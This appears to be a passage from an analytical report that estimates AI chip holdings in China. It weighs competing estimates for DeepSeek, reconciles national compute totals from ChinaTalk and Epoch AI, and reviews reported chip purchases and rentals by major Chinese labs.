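Wang and Musk had the opposite interest. If a Chinese start-up could match American models with 2,048 chips, American labs' huge spending would look wasteful. Wang's Scale AI sold data to those labs, and Musk's xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s and planned to expand it to a million. A secret stock of H100s would explain DeepSeek's success without making that spending look wasteful.

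SemiAnalysis sells research, and surprising estimates attract subscribers. But its customers also pay for accuracy, and the firm publicly rejected the more sensational claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s.

Nvidia's interests were mixed. Saying that DeepSeek had used legal H800s protected Nvidia from accusations of lax controls. But Nvidia had lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, partly because investors feared that good models would need fewer chips. A large DeepSeek fleet would have reassured them, so Nvidia also had a commercial reason to encourage the higher estimates.

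The House committee used the 60,000-chip figure to demand answers from Nvidia about its sales, and a higher number strengthened its case for tighter controls. The State Department official may have had intelligence unavailable to private analysts, but gave no number and nothing that outsiders could check.

None of these motives shows that a figure is false. DeepSeek's figure is the easiest to test because anyone can compare the reported GPU-hours with the model's size. The people who gave higher figures published no serial numbers, invoices or photographs that would allow a similar test.

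### The Blackwell allegations

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had smuggled Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips into China to train its next model. Nvidia rejected the report (Torre News, *Nvidia refutes report that China's DeepSeek is using its banned Blackwell AI*, 10 December 2025).

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official made a similar allegation, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells and that the chips were "likely clustered" at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, but gave no number and would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

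In November 2026, Unemployment Labs reported that the weights of DeepSeek's two V4 models matched Blackwell chips, while V3's matched the Hopper generation. This supports the official's claim about the type of chip with a different kind of evidence, which outsiders can examine. The official had also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from the model, but any attempt to do so missed the traces in V4's weights.

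The weights can't confirm where the Blackwells were. DeepSeek might have used them in Inner Mongolia, rented them in Southeast Asia or done both. The February allegation points to Inner Mongolia, but eight months earlier the State Department official had said that DeepSeek was seeking remote access to chips in Southeast Asia. Rented chips would not count towards an estimate of what DeepSeek owns.

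The best available chip count is Will DePue's central estimate of 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwells for the two V4 runs together. His full ranges allow for 1,000 to 10,500.

DeepSeek probably had access to more Blackwells than it used for these two runs, because labs also need chips for experiments and for serving users. SemiAnalysis estimated that the group had about five times as many H800s as it used for V3. If the same ratio applied to the Blackwells, DeepSeek would have had access to 15,000 to 20,000 of them. But there is no evidence that the ratio stayed the same, and a lab that pays smugglers' prices or rents by the hour has a strong reason to keep fewer spare chips.

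### The planned data centre at Ulanqab

In 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was developing a one-gigawatt data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Part of it should open by the end of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*, or possibly early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek had not announced the project or confirmed the planned order for Huawei chips.

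A further Bloomberg report in September gave the size of the planned order, which TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes as at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's new AI chip. *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, adds that DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models, even though Huawei designed the 950DT with training in mind. It also reports that a shortage of advanced memory limits Huawei's output this year to some hundreds of thousands of 950DTs. Huawei has other customers to supply as well, so filling the order could take more than a year.

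These reports all repeat Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed people, so they are no more independent of one another than the 2025 figures were. According to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade press, DeepSeek has said that a shortage of high-end computing limits its V4-Pro service, and that it expects to cut the price sharply once systems built from Huawei's Ascend 950 chips arrive in large numbers. This gives the general idea of a purchase some support, because it shows that DeepSeek expects the chips to become available, but it doesn't show how many DeepSeek has ordered.

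The size of the order is consistent with other estimates. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so DeepSeek's order of 160,000 equals half a year's output. That fits the reported delivery time of more than a year. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's campus at Horinger imply that each 950DT needs about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. The whole order would therefore use about 280 megawatts, which is consistent with 快科技's statement that these chips are only part of the planned capacity.

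At about half an H100 each, the 160,000 chips would provide roughly 78,000 H100e, about three times the training speed of the fleet in SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimate. Converting the whole gigawatt into chips would give about 560,000 950DTs. An estimate for December 2026 should include neither figure, because Huawei was due to launch the 950DT only in the last quarter of the year and the building is not expected to open for at least another year.

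The planned site is also easy to confuse with the data centre in the Blackwell allegation, because both are in Inner Mongolia. The US official was describing chips that DeepSeek had already used by February 2026, so they can't have been in a building that opens in late 2027, unless DeepSeek already had a smaller facility there.

### The range for early 2025 and late 2026

The table gives a defensible range for each date. The early 2025 figures cover chips that High-Flyer and DeepSeek owned or controlled. The late 2026 figures also include the Blackwells that DeepSeek used for V4, which it may have rented.

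| Date | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 12,000–60,000 | 5,200–28,000 |
| Late 2026 | 13,000–70,000 | 7,700–54,000 |

The low end of the early 2025 range counts the 10,000 A100s and 2,048 H800s reported in the group's own papers. The high end is SemiAnalysis's full breakdown, which includes the A100s and assumes that every H20 had arrived. The low end is much better supported than the high end, which depends on one firm's unnamed sources.

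About 13,000 H100e is a reasonable starting point within that range. It consists of the A100s and 10,000 H800s, a number that fits both Nvidia's sales and High-Flyer's earlier purchases. How far the true figure exceeded 13,000 depends mainly on how many H100s the group had bought.

For late 2026, the range adds DePue's lowest and highest estimates for the V4 runs, 1,000 and 10,500 Blackwells. The low end assumes that the A100s still work, and falls to about 4,500 H100e if High-Flyer has retired them all. The true total could exceed the high end, because nobody has published a credible count of the chips DeepSeek has bought or rented since early 2025 to serve its users, including any Huawei chips already installed.

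The highest estimate for early 2025 is now about five times the lowest, down from 24 times, mostly because the group's papers support a minimum above 2,048 and Wang's claim of 50,000 H100s has no independent support. For late 2026, the highest estimate is about seven times the lowest, even though the evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells is better than any evidence that it had H100s.

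## From a national total to a single lab

DeepSeek's papers and SemiAnalysis's breakdown give outsiders specific claims to test. Most other Chinese labs have no such record, so an analyst might start from a national estimate and guess the lab's share. The national estimates agree fairly well once they cover the same chips, but few people outside the companies have the information needed to divide them among labs.

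### Adding up the supply

ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate of April 2026 adds up four groups of chips.

| Source of chips | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

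ChinaTalk calls the range for the total a 90% interval, but its ends match the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. The true total would fall near either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the four errors are independent, a 90% interval would run from roughly 2.2 million to 4.0 million H100e.

Some errors may offset each other. If an analyst counts a chip as smuggled when it is actually in Malaysia serving Chinese customers, the smuggling figure will be too high and the rental figure too low. The wider range may still be safer to quote, because the ranges for smuggled and rented chips depend heavily on guesses.

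### Working back from demand

A day later, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by another analyst, Nick Corvino. Corvino estimated how many chips it takes to train and serve China's AI models, then allowed for idle chips.

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips busy serving users at an average moment | Sum of estimates for each type of use | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for serving | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
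| Chips installed for training | 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed | Serving plus training | 558,000 |
| All chips | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The 55% allows for quiet hours at night and spare capacity for busy periods. The 20% allows for chips in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run.

The largest serving item, at 50,000 H100e, is businesses' use of models through paid interfaces. Corvino began with an OpenAI report that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that usage would require at least 41,000 H100e running day and night. Corvino added guesses for other American companies and assumed Chinese demand was 40% of the American total.

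Other inputs have even less evidence behind them. Corvino assigned 30,000 H100e to recommendation systems, such as those in shopping and video apps, and 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial uses. Corvino is least confident in the second figure. The estimate also assigns only 1,000 H100e to about 300 million casual users, who are assumed to use 1,000 tokens a day each. At the rate used for businesses, they would need about 15,600 H100e. Smaller models could explain part of the difference, and using the higher figure would add only about 6% to the serving total.

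For training, Corvino took the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3 and raised them by half, believing that Chinese labs under-report. Corvino then allowed for several runs a year at each of five large labs, plus ten mid-sized labs, five state or military-linked developers, and work on video, images and self-driving cars. The total is 298 million GPU-hours, about 70 times the raised V3 figure. Corvino assumed that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours per chip per year.

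### Why the matching answers are weak confirmation

According to ChinaTalk, the two analysts worked separately and did not compare results until they had finished, so neither could have deliberately adjusted an estimate to match the other's. But the demand-side method could easily have given a very different answer. The article describes much of the work as "vibes-based guessing", and Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step. Raising that value from 10% to 30% lowers the total from 5.6 million to 1.9 million H100e.

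The last step also appears to count idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips running at a given moment. By the article's figures, about 237,000 H100e are serving users at an average moment. Spreading the training hours over a year adds 34,000, for a total of 271,000. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published total. Corvino instead divided 558,000, which already includes idle chips. The published total therefore implies that slightly under 10% of China's chips are running at any moment, just below the bottom of Corvino's range.

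The two totals also measure different things. Corvino's last step is meant to give the number of chips China has bought, while the supply-side total includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies only rent. Without the rented chips, the supply-side total is 1.8 million.

An H100e also doesn't mean quite the same thing in the supply-side count as in Corvino's estimate of what China needs for serving. China's 1.5 million H20s add only 224,000 H100e to the supply-side count, but an H20 can match or beat an H100 at serving. The H20s alone might therefore cover the 431,000 H100e that Corvino thinks China needs.

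The training figure may be too low. Bloomberg's sources said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 chips as fast as H200s. If so, Moonshot used the equivalent of 16% of Corvino's estimated training pool for the entire country. Corvino's estimate predates K3, but V4-Pro alone required about three times as much computation as V3.

The demand-side method is more useful for setting a rough minimum. If 40% to 70% of serving chips are busy, which is Corvino's range, China would need about 470,000 to 720,000 installed H100e. A national total well below that range would be hard to reconcile with estimates of how much people in China use AI, unless those estimates are too high.

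It is less useful for forecasting. Corvino also calculated that if use grew tenfold in 2026, China would need 22 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's figure for the whole world's stock at the time. The calculation assumes the idle share stays the same, but companies facing a surge in demand would use their idle chips first.

The worldwide popularity of Chinese models is also a poor starting point for this kind of estimate, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American computing infrastructure helps such models spread. For example, a company in Texas that runs DeepSeek on its own servers adds to DeepSeek's user numbers without using any of China's chips.

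### Reconciling the national figures

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI publish different totals, but their estimates for chips inside China are nearly the same. The table breaks down both totals in H100e.

| Chips in China | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD, bought legally | 460,000 | about 420,000 |
| Huawei | 701,000 | 710,000 |
| Smaller Chinese makers | 204,000 | Not counted |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 660,000 |
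| Total | about 1.82 million | about 1.79 million |

Epoch AI's own rounded comparison implies a slightly higher total of about 1.9 million H100e. Epoch AI says the nearly 300,000 H100e in known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made, which implies 1.2 million from those two sources. The rest is the median estimate for smuggling.

The totals agree partly by luck. ChinaTalk includes about 204,000 H100e from smaller Chinese makers, while Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is 208,000 higher than ChinaTalk's, so the two differences almost cancel out. Including the smaller makers and using Epoch AI's smuggling figure would give a total of about 2.0 million H100e. The estimates agree on legal purchases and Huawei because ChinaTalk took those counts from Epoch AI's data.

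China's published share of the world's computing power depends on the same choices.

| Published share | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Epoch AI | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented chips |
| About 10% | Epoch AI | Chips that ended up in China since 2022, including those China made |
| More than an eighth | ChinaTalk | Legal, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips, as of April 2026 |

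All three estimates are compatible. Adding smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese makers to Epoch AI's ownership figure brings it to about 10%, in line with the trade data, and adding rented chips brings it to 15%. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is 14% of a world total of 20 million, which is closer to "a seventh" than "an eighth".

China's share is higher still when measured by the number of chips instead of computing power. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's trade data. If those chips provide 10% of the world's computing power, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

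The world total changes quickly too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put it at just over 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in January 2026. ChinaTalk's April total for China would be 19% of that figure. The world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, China would have to go from 2.8 million to about 9 million H100e within a year to keep its share.

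China's share has probably fallen. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put it at about 15% of advanced chips in 2024 and forecast little change through 2027. But 何 reports that the United States acquired 78% of the AI computing power added in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% for the whole period since 2022.

Some similar figures measure different things. King writes that China is projected to own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, which is a smaller amount than 5% of the world's compute. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reported in October 2026 that China would have 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. That forecast covers only foreign cloud computing, while ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million covers all the compute China could use in April 2026.

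The comparison with OpenAI also depends on whether rented chips count. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as China's entire AI industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at a median of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. That nearly equals the total for chips inside China but is only about 60% of ChinaTalk's total with rented chips.

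### Dividing the total among labs

Nobody has published each developer's share of the national total, and an equal split is unrealistic because the companies differ greatly in size. Dividing ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e equally among the 20 developers in Corvino's training estimate would give each 140,000, more than twice the 54,000 at the top of the range for DeepSeek in late 2026.

Sales data rarely help in estimating a single lab's compute, because the buyer of the chips is often not the user. In Epoch AI's ownership data, for example, any chips that Alibaba buys and rents to Moonshot appear in China's total but not under Moonshot's name. Huawei's Horinger campus has the same problem on a larger scale, because its chips probably serve many customers.

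Large companies also need chips for work other than developing models. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million of them, or roughly a third. The 90% interval for DeepMind is 1.0 million to 2.5 million, or 20% to 51% of Google's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds the division inside Google and Meta unclear, although both companies disclose far more than ByteDance, which is privately owned. If a similar range applied to ByteDance, an exact figure for the company's total would still leave its model developers' share uncertain by a factor of 2.5.

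Government users take another part of the total. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought access to restricted American technology through foreign cloud services, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). State-backed data centres in China may rent to labs, run local government services or have few customers.

Some chips are mostly idle. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus Explained*, from March 2025, reports that many companies that had rushed to develop large models in 2023 had stopped training new ones, and that user demand had not yet filled the capacity this freed. The article also describes Chinese media reports of "fake" clusters that supposedly had 10,000 chips. It predicted that the surplus would end by mid-2025, so it is poor evidence of how many chips are idle now. But it shows that a country can have spare chips while its best labs are short of them,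 if the spare chips are too slow, too scattered or in the wrong hands.

Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Labs can do this to some extent, but only with chips they can connect in one place. Blablová and Rahman consider the supply of Chinese-made chips too fragmented among developers for the largest training runs. A national total includes these separate clusters even though no single lab could use them all together.

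The best data on individual labs come from Epoch AI's September 2026 dataset of compute by user, which leaves out China. Epoch AI considers leading Chinese labs within the project's scope, but says it began with American ones because its analysts know that industry better.

The American estimates show how much a disclosure can help. OpenAI has said that its computing used 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, and the top of Epoch AI's interval for its compute is only 1.7 times the bottom. For SpaceX's AI division, the ratio is 1.3. For DeepSeek in late 2026, the highest defensible estimate is about seven times the lowest. To narrow that range, analysts would need a similar power figure or a data centre known to serve only DeepSeek.

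### ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Meituan

For labs other than DeepSeek, the best public evidence comes from individual purchases and rentals. The table lists the main ones with a chip count.

| Company | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together | About 1 million H20s | 150,000 | Reportedly accumulated by April 2025, though some may not have arrived |
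| ByteDance | 10,000 H200s | 10,000 | Reportedly received by August 2026 |
| ByteDance | 36,000 Blackwells | 90,000 | Planned rental in Malaysia |
| Tencent | 10,000 H200s | 10,000 | Reportedly received by August 2026 |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Rented from a Japanese cloud company |
| Alibaba and Moonshot | 20,000 Nvidia chips | 20,000 if as fast as H200s | Reportedly supplied by Alibaba to Moonshot |
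| Meituan | 50,000 Chinese-made chips | 7,500–38,500 | Claimed by the company |

Without Meituan, these come to about 318,000 H100e, or 11% of ChinaTalk's national total. The list is far from complete. It leaves out the older A100s, A800s and H800s, nearly all Huawei chips and ByteDance's large cluster with Oracle in Johor.

ByteDance probably has the most computing power of the five labs, but its total depends more on the unknown size of the Johor cluster than on any purchase in the table. The figure of 36,000 Blackwells comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report about the company Aolani Cloud. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance* also relies on the *Journal* for ByteDance's access to B200s in Malaysia, so it isn't separate evidence.

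Tencent's H200s and rented B200s add up to 47,500 H100e. If Tencent also received a third of the H20s, its total would be about 97,500 H100e. The equal split is only a convenient assumption, since nobody has published how the three companies divided those chips. Tencent's model developers can use only part of the company's chips.

Alibaba is harder to estimate because it buys, designs and rents out chips. Its cloud customers may use many of the 470,000 chips that ChinaTalk attributes to T-Head. Alibaba's budget is also a poor guide, because inside China the supply of good chips limits the company more than money does. It plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. If Alibaba spent half of that on chips at $25,000 each, it would get more than a million, roughly equal in H100e to all the foreign chips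 that ChinaTalk thinks China has bought or smuggled.

A reasonable range for the computing Moonshot used to train K3 is 2,500 to 50,000 H100e. The low end is Will DePue's minimum of 1,000 Blackwells. The high end assumes that Bloomberg was right about the 20,000 chips but that they were Blackwells. That would fit both the traces in K3's weights and Alibaba's denial that the chips were H200s. If they were H200s, the cluster provided about 20,000 H100e, the same as DePue's high estimate of 8,000 Blackwells. The range excludes chips that Moonshot uses to serve customers. A total for several companies should count Alibaba's 20,000 chips only once.

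Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. That is one of the largest clusters any Chinese company has claimed, but its computing power depends on which chip Meituan used. The cluster would provide 38,500 H100e if the chips were Huawei 910Cs, but only 7,500 if they were as slow as T-Head's average chip.

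### What companies say about shortages

Chinese AI companies often say they need more chips. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations about the race with the United States. A writer for Understanding AI spent ten days visiting several of the best-known Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, and concluded that a computing shortage was holding them back. Tencent's president gave investors a similar warning in November, and DeepSeek has blamed a shortage for limits on its V4-Pro service.

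These accounts make it unlikely that leading labs have many good chips sitting idle. But they don't show how many chips the labs have, because whether a company is short of chips depends on what it wants to do. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than any published estimate for a Chinese lab, and has still moved to secure more.

A lab can also be short of chips partly because it lacks money. Brookings attributes Chinese start-ups' limited computing power to their small budgets as well as to export controls. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. A start-up that can't afford Alibaba's rental prices would describe itself as short of chips even if Alibaba had some to spare.

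Companies may exaggerate a shortage to explain why their models trail American ones, to justify higher prices or to win subsidies. A lab that trained on smuggled chips has another reason to say it has too few. A company that wants to reassure customers or investors may instead play down a shortage, and one that depends on Beijing's goodwill may not want to suggest that Huawei's chips are inadequate. Tencent's warning deserves somewhat more weight than a remark at a conference, because a listed company can face legal trouble for misleading investors.
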